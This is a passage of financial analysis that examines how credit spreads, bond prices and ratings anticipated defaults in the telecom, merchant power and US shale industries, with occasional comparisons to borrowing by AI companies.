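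WorldCom sold bonds in May, as the traders had expected. The $11.9 billion deal was then the largest bond sale by an American company, and investors ordered at least twice that amount. The ten-year bonds paid a spread of 245 bp.

But a company usually sells a lot of bonds because it needs a lot of cash. WorldCom had $6 billion of short-term commercial paper outstanding and $3.5 billion of bonds coming due. An analyst at Lehman Brothers told GlobalCapital that investors were noticing that it had the largest cash needs of any telecom provider. The supply explanation and the credit explanation were therefore both based on WorldCom's need for cash. Similarly, discounting an AI borrower's spread today because "it is only supply" leaves open the question of why the company needs to borrow so much.

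In March 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, began to question WorldCom's accounts. The spread on its five-year CDS rose from about 350 bp on March 13 to as much as 550 bp the next day. GlobalCapital's *Bulge Bracket Firms Cause WorldCom Blow Out* named Salomon Smith Barney and JPMorgan among the buyers. A trader told GlobalCapital that firms were hedging the credit lines they had granted to the company, some in trades of more than $25 million, when $10 million was normal. A good part of the jump therefore probably came from banks protecting existing loans, although they did turn out to need the protection.

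KMV, a firm that Moody's bought in 2002, used a company's share price and debts to estimate its chance of default within a year. According to the firm's *EDF Case Study*, the estimate for WorldCom was 0.09% in 1998, about what one would expect of a company rated AA-. By the end of 2000, WorldCom's share price had fallen from nearly $72 to $14, and the estimate had risen to 1.33%.

| Date | Credit price | Agency ratings | KMV one-year estimate |
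|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2001 | 2010 bonds at 260 bp | A3 / BBB+ | 1.33% (end of 2000) |
| Mid-March 2002 | CDS from 350 to 550 bp | BBB+ from S&P, negative outlook | 1.98% |
| Late April 2002 | CDS from 400–500 bp to bids of 2,000 bp | Cuts by all three big agencies | 7.72%, then 12.27% |
| May 9–10, 2002 | Many bonds in the low 40s | Junk | 20%, the maximum |

The 2,000 bp quote was only a bid for protection on WorldCom. According to the trade bulletin *Credit Markets Update* of June 26, nobody had offered to sell any since late April, when the company published a grim forecast and its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, resigned on April 30. Converted in the usual way, 2,000 bp implies a 28% chance of default within a year and 81% within five, but sellers would evidently have demanded more. On the day Ebbers left, *WorldCom spreads blow out* found no trader who had sold one-year protection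 for cash up front. "We do not expect WorldCom debt to run for five years," one trader said. Worried lenders could therefore no longer hedge at the most alarming quotes.

On June 25, WorldCom dismissed its finance chief and admitted that it had misreported billions of dollars of expenses. The next day its euro bonds traded at 11% of face value, according to Euromoney's *Navigating the credit minefield*. GlobalCapital's *Plummeting Paper and People Moves* reported that quotes for its bank loans had dropped from 81 to 12–16, although nobody traded at those levels. Holders of CDS could not yet collect, because, as *US Credit Market Update* noted at the end of that week, no credit event had occurred. WorldCom missed $79 million of interest on July 15 and filed for bankruptcy on July 21.

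### What investors could see behind false accounts

WorldCom's fraud is an obvious excuse for the narrow spreads of 2001. Investors were relying on reported profits that did not exist, and prices cannot reveal facts that a few executives are hiding.

WorldCom's accounting fraud is a weaker excuse for missing its distress than it seems. The company had recorded ordinary running costs as investment, which inflated profit by spreading those costs over many years but did not change the amount of cash leaving the company. Altman and Bana (2002), in *Defaults & Returns on High Yield Bonds*, note that the earnings were fraudulent but the free cash flow was not. They ran WorldCom's figures through Altman's Z-score, a bankruptcy formula that combines a handful of ratios from the accounts. On the first-quarter numbers, WorldCom looked like a B+ company, or at worst CCC+, while the agencies still rated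 it investment grade. Its failure did not look certain, but it looked like a junk-rated company long before anyone described it as one.

The price of a bond about to mature gives a rough idea of how much risk investors had recognised just before the disclosure. WorldCom's 7.375% notes were due in January 2003, less than seven months away, and GlobalCapital's *High-Yield Roundup* reported that bids for them fell from 73 to 18. At 73, a buyer stood to gain 27 if the company repaid and, with 40% recovery, to lose 33 if it defaulted, so the buyer would break even at about a 45% chance of default. At 14% recovery, the break-even chance was about 31%. Either way, investors thought default by January was a serious possibility before the June 25 disclosure showed them it was close to certain.

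Altman and Bana believe that WorldCom went bankrupt because it lost its credibility and could then no longer refinance its enormous debt. If so, the accounting disclosure helped cause the default. A company that must keep borrowing can fail soon after lenders stop trusting it, whatever its network is worth. Investors could not have known about the false entries, but WorldCom's dependence on refinancing was visible in 2001, and they could have charged more for that risk.

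Investors did charge more when they suspected accounting problems after the energy trader Enron collapsed. GlobalCapital's *Cable & Wireless Spreads Balloon On Accounting Concerns* reports that accounting doubts raised the cost of credit protection on the British operator from about 180 to 250 bp in a few days. The dispute concerned how Cable & Wireless booked sales of network capacity as revenue, and its method followed British accounting rules. Investors who cannot tell which accounts are false charge more to every company whose accounts look similar, so a fraud at one company causes false alarms about others in its industry.

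### Defaults and losses

American and Canadian companies defaulted on $96.9 billion of junk bonds in 2002, or 12.8% of the market, the highest rate in Altman and Bana's series. Without WorldCom the rate would have been 9.27%, a little below the 1991 figure. Telecoms accounted for 52% of the defaulted dollars, or 31% if WorldCom is excluded from the total. Europe's junk market, which was smaller, younger and dominated by telecoms, fared much worse. Its companies defaulted on €17.7 billion of the €43.7 billion outstanding at the start of the year, a rate of 40.5%, and telecoms made up well over 90% of the defaults.

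Defaulted telecom bonds were worth about 16 cents on the dollar, compared with 25 cents for all junk defaults in 2002 and a historical median of 39. Altman and Bana blame the quantity of defaulted debt, which far exceeded what the specialised funds that buy it could absorb. The type of asset probably lowered prices further, because when several builders fail together, their creditors have to sell competing networks to the same few buyers.

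How well bond prices predicted these losses depends on the date. Global Crossing's bonds traded at 15 in October 2001, too low to reflect a 40% recovery. Earlier defaults had also given investors a warning, since defaulted telecom bonds averaged only 19 to 26 cents on the dollar in each year from 1998 to 2000. WorldCom's bond prices were harder to interpret. Its long bonds traded in the low 40s in May 2002, and a price of 42 was consistent with either near-certain default and 40% recovery or about a two-in-three chance of default and 14% recovery. The bonds fell to 14 by July, so anyone who had bought them in May lost two-thirds of their money.

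Creditors who held on did better than those who sold just after the default. GlobalCapital's *Distressed Analysts Debate Value Of WorldCom Bonds* quoted an analyst who thought the bonds, then trading at 13.5, would reach the 40s or 50s; his or her firm owned some. That was optimistic, but WorldCom's initial reorganisation plan offered senior lenders about 35.9 cents on the dollar, according to GlobalCapital's *WorldCom Weakens Despite Settlement*. On that figure, the price just after default implied a loss of 86 cents when the final loss was 64, though a fund forced to sell in July 2002 did lose the 86.

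Recovery could also vary widely within one company. Williams's bonds were worth 16 after its default, but its bank loans traded at 72–74. The loans rose to the mid-to-high 80s when Level 3, another fibre builder, was reported to be bidding $1.1 billion for the company. GlobalCapital's *Bid Buzz Causes Williams Communications To Jump* reported that the offer would have repaid the banks in full. WorldCom's loans and bonds, by contrast, traded within about a point of each other. A single recovery assumption for "telecom debt" would have been far too low for Williams's bank loans and too high for its bonds.

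Altman and Bana's yearly figures allow a rough test of the level of spreads in the junk market as a whole. An investor who bought the average junk bond at the end of 1999 earned a spread of 497 bp a year, or about 15% over three years. Default losses over those years were about 22% of face value, or 19% excluding the 2002 losses on bonds originally rated investment grade, such as WorldCom's. The spread did not cover defaults, let alone pay for bearing risk. An investor who waited until the end of 2000 earned 944 bp a year, or 19% over two years, against losses of 15–18%. These comparisons are approximate because the bonds in the market changed every year, and a longer period would include better years. But over the long run lenders have earned about twice what they lost to defaults, while the investors of late 1999 earned about two-thirds to three-quarters of what they lost.

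### The false alarms

Investors charged too little for credit risk in 1999, but by the summer of 2002 they were charging too much for many companies. On May 1, the day after Ebbers resigned, buyers were bidding 580 bp for protection on AT&T, according to that day's *Credit Markets Update*. The price had been about 300 bp the previous Friday. The network equipment makers Ericsson and Alcatel were quoted at 370–390 bp that spring in GlobalCapital's *Spreads Widen On Telecom Vendors After Ericsson Placed On Review*. A Moody's analyst explained that both suffered from telecom operators' reluctance to invest. Their customers' overbuilding had hurt them, and chip suppliers might suffer similarly if AI companies cut their orders.

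Those quotes imply five-year default probabilities of about 38% for AT&T and 27% for the two equipment makers. The WorldCom disclosure pushed them much higher. The table converts the midpoints of the June 26 quotes into default probabilities, first assuming 40% recovery and then using the 16% that telecom bonds actually fetched.

| Company | CDS on June 26, 2002 | Implied five-year default probability, 40% recovery | Same, 16% recovery |
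|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 675 bp | 43% | 33% |
| France Telecom | 710 bp | 45% | 34% |
| AT&T | 735 bp | 46% | 35% |
| Alcatel | 900 bp | 53% | 41% |
| Ericsson | 975 bp | 56% | 44% |

Added up, the first column of probabilities predicts 2.4 defaults among the five companies, and the second predicts 1.9. None of them defaulted.

Four more companies survived and kept paying their debts after investors priced them for serious trouble, bringing the total to at least nine. Protection on AT&T Wireless reached about 650 bp during the slump, according to GlobalCapital's *AT&T Spreads Blow Out On Sector Woes*. In the last week of June 2002, bonds of the mobile operator Nextel fell to 49 and those of American Tower, which owns transmission masts, fell to 54.5. Level 3's loans had traded at 60 the previous autumn. Nextel's loans dipped into the high 70s in June but later recovered to around 88.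 A dealer quoted in GlobalCapital's *Nextel Breaks Through Glass Ceiling* attributed the rise to investors' growing belief that the business was healthy.

All nine companies survived, but this is limited evidence that the prices were too high, because the companies were listed because they survived and most of the quotes come from the worst week of the panic. Protection on AT&T and Sprint was already 100 bp cheaper by the end of that week. The nine companies' fates were also linked. If the five in the table had been independent, the chance of all five surviving would have been only about 4% at the odds in the first column. But several might have failed together if the slump had lasted another year, so their joint survival is closer to one piece of evidence than to five. It is consistent with the earlier finding that spreads on weak companies overstate default risk, but it doesn't show by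 how much.

Some of the false alarms also concerned companies that were in distress but did not default. When Ericsson's CDS stood near 380 bp, the company had said that it would not make a profit until 2003, and it was preparing to sell new shares to its existing shareholders. Traders told GlobalCapital that the share sale could bring the CDS price down again. Ericsson was in distress by any ordinary standard, and its shareholders bore much of the cost of ensuring that creditors were repaid in full.

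### Ranking and timing

Investors judged the companies' relative risk poorly when the bonds were sold. *10 billion BT deal caps telecom borrowing spree* (2000) reports that BT paid 265 bp over Treasuries on its ten-year bonds. WorldCom paid 245 bp five months later, yet BT survived and WorldCom went bankrupt. Market conditions differed between the two dates, but the 20 bp gap is little evidence that investors knew which company to avoid.

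By the autumn of 2001, loan prices ranked three telecoms companies in the right order, but by tiny margins. GlobalCapital's *Global Crossing's Levels Sink on Revenue Projection* put McLeodUSA's loans in the low 50s, Global Crossing's in the high 50s and Level 3's at 60. McLeodUSA and Global Crossing were both bankrupt by the end of January 2002. Level 3 survived, but dealers attributed the strength of its loans to its offer to buy back bonds.

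Just before WorldCom's forecast in April 2002, its CDS traded at 400–500 bp, compared with roughly 350–390 bp for Ericsson and Alcatel, about 300 bp for AT&T, and 40–60 bp for Nokia and Siemens. Again, the company that failed had the highest spread. The gap between WorldCom and Ericsson, however, was about 100 bp or less, while the gap between Ericsson and Nokia was around 300 bp. Investors could separate strong companies from weak ones quite well, but they could not pick out the weak company that was about to fail until less than three months before it did.

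Whether that was early enough depends on the creditor. GlobalCapital's *Telecom Still Under Pressure* reports that bids for the loans of Teligent, a small telephone company, fell from 99 in December 1999 to 60 in January 2001 and then to about 20. Its lenders therefore had a long warning before it defaulted. The price of Global Crossing's notes gave buyers no warning in January 2001, and by October similar notes fetched only 15. Buyers of WorldCom's ten-year bonds in May 2001 also got no warning from the price. The market did move early enough for the banks that hedged in March 2002. A bank that insured $10 million of WorldCom debt at 535 bp paid less than $200,000 in premiums before the July bankruptcy, and with the bonds at 14, the protection was worth $8.6 million.

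## Merchant power, 2001 to 2005: Enron, Mirant and Calpine

WorldCom's bankruptcy made borrowing harder for companies outside telecoms too, including America's merchant power companies. These companies had built power stations, mostly with borrowed money, to sell electricity at market prices. In 2002 investors priced much of the industry as if it were about to default. Several companies did default, but more survived, and it was hard to tell from the prices which ones would.

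### Too many power stations

Before the mid-1990s, an independent power producer normally found a long-term customer, such as a utility or a factory, and then built the plant. Deregulation allowed producers to sell at market prices instead. Wall Street was even more eager to finance the new plants than the companies were to build them, according to Ireland's *An Examination of Distress in the Electric Power Industry* (2005). Calpine, a Californian builder of gas-fired plants, grew from about 2,100 megawatts of capacity in 1998 to 12,100 in 2001 and was aiming for 70,000 by 2005. Over the same three years, the debt of its rival NRG Energy rose from about $500 million to $9.4 billion.

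The companies all built plants that looked profitable at the electricity prices of the day, and the extra supply pushed those prices down when the plants opened. The companies had also expected old coal plants to close, but gas became more expensive, so utilities kept the coal plants running. By 2003 almost every region of the United States had more generating capacity than it needed, and according to projectfinance.law's *The “End Game” For Merchant Power*, forecasters expected the surplus to last until as late as 2010 to 2014 in many areas.

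A long-term buyer protected a plant from the fall in prices. At AES, which owned plants around the world, plants with long-term contracts made up 42% of capacity in 2001 and brought in 31% of pre-tax income, the same share as the year before. Plants that sold mostly at market prices made up 38% of capacity, but their share of income fell from 21% to 9%. The protection depended on the buyer's credit, however. IJGlobal's *Powering up* reports that two AES projects were downgraded because they relied on contracts with Williams, an energy group in trouble. A data centre with a single AI tenant depends on that tenant's credit in the same way.

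### Enron's last six months

Enron mainly traded electricity and gas, and its accounts were fraudulent, so Ireland leaves it out of the industry's totals. Its failure still set off the crisis, and six months earlier investors had considered it one of the safer companies. In June 2001, GlobalCapital's *California Energy Suppliers Cheapen On Dispute With State* put Enron's 2006 bonds at 165 bp over Treasuries. Ten-year bonds paid 190 bp at Dynegy and 356 bp at Calpine, and thirty-year bonds at Williams paid 225 bp. Enron's spread was the smallest partly because shorter bonds usually pay smaller spreads, but it was also the first of the four to go bankrupt. At an assumed 40% recovery rate, its spread implied a 13% chance of default within five years and less than 2% within six months.

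*Corporate Yield Spreads* (Longstaff, Mithal and Neis, 2004) uses the price of Enron's CDS to estimate the default rate it implied over the company's final year. The rate rose slowly, from about 1.5% a year at the end of 2000 to 2.5% in late August 2001. Around October 11, the price of CDS protection fell from 315 to 275 bp after Enron agreed to sell an Oregon utility, which reassured investors that it could finance itself, according to GlobalCapital's *Enron Tightens In Wake Of Utility Sale*.

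The first press reports of major financial problems at Enron appeared around October 16. By about the end of the month, default protection on Enron cost 800 bp, according to GlobalCapital's *Enron Widens As Investor Confidence Weakens*. That price implies about a 12% chance of default within a year and 49% within five. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

The rating agencies reacted even later. When protection reached 800 bp, Moody's still rated Enron Baa1, three steps above junk, and analysts told GlobalCapital that the long-term outlook was stable. Marmery notes in *Upgrading the rating process* that the agencies rated Enron investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy. *Defaults hit new record levels, says Moody's* notes that Enron's bonds had traded at junk-like spreads "long before" the downgrades. Judging by the CDS quotes, though, investors were clearly treating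 Enron as junk only about a month before the agencies did.

Some lenders had noticed problems earlier. GlobalCapital's *ENRON Debt Sliced In Half As Company Teeters On Bankruptcy* quotes one that had refused to renew a credit line in May because the interest was low, the share price was falling and senior managers were changing. Others still valued Enron's loans at face value in late summer. The loans fell to about 50 cents on the dollar in November, then to the low 20s when Dynegy abandoned its plan to buy the company.

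### How a downgrade drained cash

Power traders often agree months in advance to deliver electricity, so each side has to trust the other to pay. Companies with investment-grade ratings could usually trade without posting collateral. Once a company's rating fell to junk, its trading partners could demand cash or a bank guarantee. Many loan agreements had similar clauses. A downgrade could therefore drain a company's cash just when borrowing had become hard, and the cash shortage could then justify another downgrade.

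NRG shows how large these demands could be. It had guaranteed some of its projects' debts and promised to post collateral if it lost its investment-grade rating. Ireland calculates that a downgrade in December 2001 would have cost it about $960 million: $200 million to cover debt payments, $400 million for its trading business and $360 million for equity it had promised to a construction programme. NRG earned $954 million that year before interest, tax and depreciation.

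S&P and Moody's cut NRG to junk on July 26 and 29, 2002. The downgrades required NRG to post roughly $1 billion in collateral, which it never did, and it missed interest payments on September 16. Its bonds had traded at about face value until late June. If investors had seen a one-in-five chance of a downgrade that would bankrupt the company, with creditors recovering half their money, the price would have been about ten cents on the dollar lower. Moody's had not mentioned the collateral clauses when it put NRG's rating on review in December 2001, so investors may not have known how much collateral a downgrade would require.

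After Enron collapsed, S&P surveyed about 1,000 investment-grade companies and found that about half had such clauses. In May 2002 it named 24 companies that faced what it called a "credit cliff", eight of them in power and energy, according to Electric Utility Week's *S&P Sees Eight Power Firms at Risk of Liquidity Crisis If Downgraded* (2002). NRG was not among the eight. PG&E National Energy Group was, but the company estimated its exposure to a downgrade at only about $144 million, and S&P had just affirmed its BBB rating. IJGlobal reports that rating triggers then sent the company into a credit spiral, and it went bankrupt in July 2003.

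Companies could reduce the danger if they acted before the downgrade. Williams, also on the list, and Reliant Resources both survived. In the first quarter of 2002, Williams cut the debt it might have to repay early from $816 million to $182 million. When Moody's downgraded Reliant to junk that July, the company had about $1.2 billion in cash and unused credit lines, the *Houston Chronicle* reported. Reliant expected to need at most $650 million for collateral, even if S&P also downgraded it.

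The usual conversion from spreads to probabilities assumes a constant default rate, which describes such a company poorly. NRG was fairly safe at one rating and almost certain to fail one step lower, so a forecaster needed to know the terms of its guarantees as well as its spread.

### The industry in 2002

In the week of Enron's bankruptcy, five-year protection rose from 180 to 295 bp on Williams and from 225 to 325 bp on El Paso, a pipeline and energy group. Protection on Dynegy, which Enron was suing over the failed takeover, reached about 450 bp, according to GlobalCapital's *Energy Sector Spreads Blow Out After Enron Collapse*.

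Some investors had to sell because they could not hold junk bonds, while others saw a bargain. In GlobalCapital's *Buy-Siders See Opportunity In Energy Selloff*, a portfolio manager at American Express Financial Advisors said the firm had a large position in the bonds of Mirant, Calpine and NRG, three companies that later defaulted. "These are assets that are fairly easy to value, unlike Enron," he said.

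By June 2002, dealers were quoting protection on Williams at 730–825 bp, according to *Credit Markets Update*, although Moody's still rated the company one notch above junk. The midpoint implies a 48% chance of default within five years. The curve had also inverted, so short-term protection cost more per year than long-term protection. Investors were worried that Williams would soon run out of cash. Protection on El Paso then cost 340–390 bp, but it reached 1,050 bp that summer, according to GlobalCapital's *Credit Protection On El Paso Tightens*, and 1,250 bp the following winter, according to its *El Paso Spreads Blow Out On Bad News*.

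Ireland's price history shows the long-term bonds of both AES and Calpine falling to around 30 cents on the dollar in the autumn of 2002. But GlobalCapital's *Debt Exchanges Catching On As Primary Junk Market Remains Weak* reports October bids of 93.5 for $300 million of AES notes due that December. (Ireland gives about 30 for these notes as well, but that looks like the price of the longer bonds.) Assuming 40% recovery, a buyer at 93.5 would break even with about an 11% chance of default by December. Investors expected AES to get through the winter but doubted that it would last much longer.

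AES was in distress but avoided bankruptcy by offering the December noteholders part of their money in cash and the rest in new secured notes. They accepted in December, after AES raised the cash part from 50% to 65%.

### Who failed and who survived

Mirant, which had borrowed for plants much as NRG had, filed for bankruptcy in July 2003. Two months earlier, its bank loans were trading at 83–85, according to GlobalCapital's *Mirant Drops With Debt Restructuring Plan*. The table compares prices before each company's outcome was known with what happened next.

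| Company | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NRG | Bonds near 100, June 2002 | Missed interest payments in September 2002 |
| Mirant | Loans at 83–85, May 2003 | Bankrupt in July 2003 |
| Calpine | Bonds in the low 30s, autumn 2002 | Refinanced in 2003, bankrupt in December 2005 |
| AES | Bonds at about 30, October 2002 | Survived |
| Williams | CDS at 730–825 bp, June 2002 | Survived |
| El Paso | CDS at 1,250 bp, early 2003 | Survived |
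| Dynegy | CDS at about 450 bp, December 2001 | Survived the episode |

Debt prices ranked the companies in nearly the reverse order of how long they lasted. AES and Calpine, with the cheapest bonds, outlasted NRG and Mirant, whose debt was priced as much safer. This comparison is rough because the prices come from different dates and bank loans usually recover more than bonds. But NRG and Williams can be compared in June 2002. For most of that month, investors valued NRG's bonds at about face value, while they gave Williams roughly even odds of surviving five years. NRG missed a payment within three months.

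Other methods did no better. In late 2002, the agencies rated Mirant B1/BB, higher than AES at B3/B+ and Dynegy at B3/B, according to GlobalCapital's *Investors Look For Value As Utilities Hit The Junkyard*. Ireland tried a version of Altman's Z-score, the bankruptcy formula that had flagged WorldCom as a junk-rated company. It gave nearly every power company a low score both before and during the crisis, so it did not distinguish the ones that failed from the rest.

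Ireland attributes much of the difference to management. Before NRG's downgrade in July 2002, Calpine had cut $3.2 billion of planned spending and raised $2.5 billion in new financing, and AES had agreed to asset sales worth $780 million. NRG had sold nothing and was still pursuing a $1.5 billion acquisition. Investors could have seen much of this at the time, although such explanations are easier to give in hindsight.

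Bond prices were too pessimistic overall. Ireland counts a company as distressed if its bonds yielded at least 1,000 bp more than the average junk bond. Altman and Fanjul (2004), in *Defaults and Returns in the High Yield Bond Market*, put the average junk spread at 856 bp at the end of 2002, so distress meant a spread of roughly 1,850 bp or more. With 40% recovery, a spread of 1,850 bp implies a 60% chance of default within three years. Sixteen power companies on Ireland's lists were in distress or default in 2002 or 2003, so about ten should have defaulted by the end of 2005. Six did, including Calpine. With 20% recovery, the expected number falls to eight. Spreads stayed that wide for only some months, and the companies' default risks were correlated, so this is weak evidence about how large the error was.

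Credit markets judged the timing of bankruptcy less accurately than the level of risk. Enron's CDS gave investors about six weeks' warning, and NRG's bonds gave less than three months. Calpine's bonds signalled bankruptcy too early, in 2002, three years before it happened.

### Selling at the low

A forecaster who sold AES bonds at 30 in October 2002, expecting a default, missed one of the best recoveries in the junk market. GlobalCapital reported that by July 2003 AES's 2009 notes were at 95.5, even after a drop that week, and a long-dated Williams bond was at 90. The companies had sold assets and persuaded lenders to wait. IJGlobal's *Mind the gap* lists AES, Allegheny, Dynegy, El Paso, Reliant and Williams among those that postponed repaying their debts in early 2003. Ratings lagged bond prices on the way up too. Moody's still rated Williams Caa1, deep in junk, when one of its ten-year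 bonds traded at 86, according to GlobalCapital's *James Ivey*.

The surplus of power stations remained, but lenders had become more willing to lend, and not only to power companies. Altman and Fanjul calculate that American junk bonds as a whole returned 30.6% in 2003, as the average spread fell from 856 to 374 bp. A forecaster could have been right about electricity prices and still wrong about whether AES would default, because that depended on whether the company could refinance.

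Selling Calpine's bonds at their low was a mistake, even though the company eventually failed. At such a low price, selling made sense only if the default came soon. Instead, Calpine refinanced $3.3 billion of debt, and its 8.5% bonds recovered to about 80 by the end of 2003. Even someone who bought them at 32 in October 2002 and held them until the bankruptcy would have collected about 25 in interest and still had bonds worth about 19, for a total of about 44.

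The later slide in Calpine's bonds gave a more useful warning. They were down to about 70 cents on the dollar in March 2005. That autumn, GlobalCapital's *Calpine's Bonds Trade Up On Financing* quoted an analyst who estimated the company's debt at 20 times its yearly earnings and expected it to file for bankruptcy by 2007, if not sooner. Calpine removed its chief executive and finance chief on November 29. The next day, buyers of protection against its default had to pay 45% of the insured amount up front plus 500 bp a year, as GlobalCapital's *Calpine Protection Trades Upfront* reports. Ignoring interest rates, that price implies about a 90% chance of default within five years if creditors recover 40% of what they are owed, or 73% if they recover 19%. Calpine filed on December 20.

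### What creditors recovered

Power companies' creditors generally did much better than those of the fibre builders, whose defaulted bonds were worth about 16 cents on the dollar. NRG's unsecured creditors recovered about 50%. In Altman and Fanjul's figures for 2003, bonds that had once been investment grade, including Mirant's and NRG's, averaged 57 cents just after default.

Mirant's creditors did best, provided they waited. In September 2003, two months after the bankruptcy, GlobalCapital (2003) reported quotes of 45–46 for one of Mirant's bank credit lines. By the autumn of 2005, that line was trading at 117 and two of Mirant's bonds were at 110–122, according to Credit Investment News. Buyers expected to receive shares in the reorganised company, and NRG had just agreed to pay $5.8 billion for another power producer. Mirant's business proved able to cover the debts on which it had defaulted,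 so even a correct forecast of default would have been a poor guide to the final loss.

Calpine's unsecured creditors fared much worse. The auction to settle default insurance on Calpine set the recovery rate at 19.125%, according to GlobalCapital's *Calpine CDS Auction Sets Low Recovery Rate*, less than half the 40% usually assumed. ISDA's *2006 Calpine CDS Protocol* (2006) had scheduled the auction for January 17, 2006. Bond investors had priced in about that loss by December, at least, when the bonds were at 20 cents on the dollar just before the bankruptcy filing, according to GlobalCapital's *Calpine Bonds Drop On Bankruptcy Rumblings*.

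Lenders with first claim on Calpine's assets lost nothing. GlobalCapital's *Hedge Funds Swoop Into Calpine Second Lien Debt* reports that the debt they held traded at 101 cents on the dollar or more after the bankruptcy, because the collateral was worth more than they were owed. In 2003, banks had often demanded better security in return for extending power companies' loans. These deals kept companies operating but left fewer assets for unsecured bondholders if the companies later failed.

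## US shale oil and gas, 2014 to 2020

Like the merchant power companies, which built plants for electricity prices that did not last, shale producers risked investing for oil prices that would not hold. The oil price also determined how much they could borrow. The industry went through two waves of defaults, one after oil prices collapsed in 2014 and another during the 2020 pandemic. Comparing them can show whether investors priced the second wave any better than the first.

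### Borrowing against oil in the ground

Shale producers force water and sand into rock to free the oil and gas inside. Banks lend to them against their reserves, meaning the oil and gas they can profitably extract. A bank estimates what the reserves would earn at an assumed oil price and caps the loan at a fraction of that value. It usually recalculates the cap, called the borrowing base, twice a year.

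If a producer has ten million barrels that cost $35 each to extract, its reserves would earn $650 million at an oil price of $100 but only $150 million at $50. Halving the oil price therefore cuts the value of the reserves by 77%. A bank that lends up to half of that value would lower its cap from $325 million to $75 million, and a producer that had already borrowed $200 million would have to repay $125 million just as its income fell. In practice, banks lowered their caps in steps. The *2016 Oilfield Services Bankruptcy Tracker* (2016), from Haynes Boone, a law firm that counts oil bankruptcies, mentions a survey in which lenders and borrowers expected the cuts in spring 2016 to average more than 30%.

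Producers also sold junk bonds, which mostly ranked behind the bank loans. They needed the money because a shale well's output drops steeply after the first year or two, so a company has to keep drilling to maintain its output. According to BIS's *Oil and debt* (2015), the smaller American producers invested far more than they earned from selling oil, and their debt relative to their assets had almost doubled on average. A producer that could no longer borrow would soon have less oil to sell and the same debt to repay.

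### Spreads and defaults, 2014 to 2018

The BIS puts the average spread on junk energy bonds at 330 bp in June 2014, when oil cost over $105 a barrel. The spread had more than doubled by December, according to *US energy high-yield bonds spur default risk*, and passed 800 bp in February 2015, so 750 bp is a fair guess for the end of 2014. Peritus Asset Management's *This Week in High Yield* (2016) gives 1,676 bp in January 2016, above the record from the financial crisis. The spread probably peaked a bit higher around February 11, when oil bottomed at $26.

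By December 2016, the overall junk bond spread was as low as 401 bp, according to Energy Voice. IHS Markit's *High yield bonds burdened less by oil* (2016) reported that energy companies had paid as little as 45 bp more than other junk borrowers that autumn. Adding the two figures gives an estimate of about 450 bp for energy companies.

The table gives the default probabilities these spreads imply over one and two years, first assuming the usual 40% recovery and then the 6% that bondholders recovered from the producers that went bankrupt in 2015.

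| Date | Spread | Implied, 40% recovery (1 yr / 2 yrs) | Implied, 6% recovery (1 yr / 2 yrs) | Actual (1 yr / 2 yrs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 330 bp | 5% / 10% | 3% / 7% | 2.6% / about 16% |
| End of 2014 | about 750 bp | 12% / 22% | 8% / 15% | about 7% / 26% |
| January 2016 | 1,676 bp | 24% / 43% | 16% / 30% | about 19% / 22% |
| End of 2016 | about 450 bp | 7% / 14% | 5% / 9% | about 3% / under 10% |

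The actual default rates come from separate figures published by the rating agency Fitch. Its energy default rate rose from 2.6% in the year to July 2015 (Oil & Gas Journal, *Fitch notes increase in energy-default rate*, 2015) to 13% in the year to about the end of April 2016 (Fitch Ratings, *New Filings Propel US Energy HY Default Rate to Record 13%*, 2016), and was nearly 19% for 2016 as a whole (Holland, 2021). Energy companies defaulted on $14.9 billion in 2015 and $39 billion in 2016 (Fitch Ratings, *US HY Default Rate Forecast at 3%; Energy to 3% in 2017*, 2016), so the rate for 2015 was probably about 7%.

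The last row is the least reliable because the 3% was Fitch's forecast for 2017. Producers, the weakest part of the sector, had a default rate of 5.8% in the year to May 2018, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Defaults continue in US energy despite higher oil prices* (2018).

Bankruptcies followed the same course. Haynes Boone counted 42 North American producers filing in 2015, 70 in 2016, 24 in 2017 and 28 in 2018.

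### Did June 2014 give any warning?

The average junk bond paid a spread of about 320 bp in late June 2014, according to RealClearMarkets' *Happy Anniversary, High Yield and Oil* (2017). Lenders therefore charged energy companies about 10 bp more than the average junk borrower. The two figures may come from different indices, but the gap was clearly small. Someone who bought the average energy bond that month earned about 6.6% in spread over two years and lost about 15% to defaults.

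The 330 bp spread in June 2014 looked reasonable given past defaults. Fitch's long-term average default rate for energy was 1.9% a year, which at 40% recovery means annual losses of about 115 bp. That left more than 200 bp as compensation for risk. But by January 2021, after two busts, Fitch put the average since 2001 at just over 5% a year, which implies annual losses of about 300 bp and would have left almost no compensation for risk in the June 2014 spread.

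Oil traders did not foresee the collapse either. The BIS notes that the price of oil for delivery years ahead stayed fairly stable until November 2014, when the OPEC cartel decided not to cut production, and then fell by about $15 in two weeks. It would be unfair to expect bond investors to forecast oil better than oil traders did, but they could have charged for the risk of a fall, because the growth in borrowing was public knowledge. Energy's share of the main American junk bond indices had grown from under 10% to about 15% in five years. That fits Greenwood and Hanson's finding that debt growth among weak companies can be a sign of trouble when spreads are not.

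The narrow spreads of mid-2014 gave no warning to anyone who lent then. But the spread had more than doubled by the end of the year. Lenders who looked again at that point had about a year and a half before energy defaults peaked in the second quarter of 2016, compared with about six weeks for Enron's lenders.

### Did the peak exaggerate?

S&P Global's *Oil recovery lifts high yield bonds* (2016) reports that oil and gas bonds had gained about 50% from their February lows by early June 2016. This rebound does not necessarily mean that investors had priced in far too many defaults.

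High returns are weak evidence of that, because the bonds that default in a panic are usually cheap already. Suppose an investor buys ten bonds, each with a face value of $100. Two cost $15 each, default and end up worth $6, while the other eight cost $65 each and rise to $90. The investor pays $550 and ends with $732, a gain of 33%, even though a fifth of the bonds defaulted, because the defaults lost only $18.

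The default rates in the table are a better check. The peak spread implied a one-year default rate of 24% with the usual recovery rate, or 16% with the rate bondholders had been getting, which is close to the actual figure of about 19%. The formula assumes the bonds traded near face value, and correcting for their low prices would raise the 24% considerably but barely change the 16%. Over two years, the spread implied that 30–43% would default, but only 22% did, so most of the overestimate was for the second year.

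By then oil had doubled. Nobody knew in January 2016 that it would, and a forecaster who took seriously the chance that oil would stay below $30 could have defended a two-year figure of 30%. On the level test, the peak spread was too high over two years by between a third and a factor of two, and one industry in one oil cycle is too little evidence to narrow that range.

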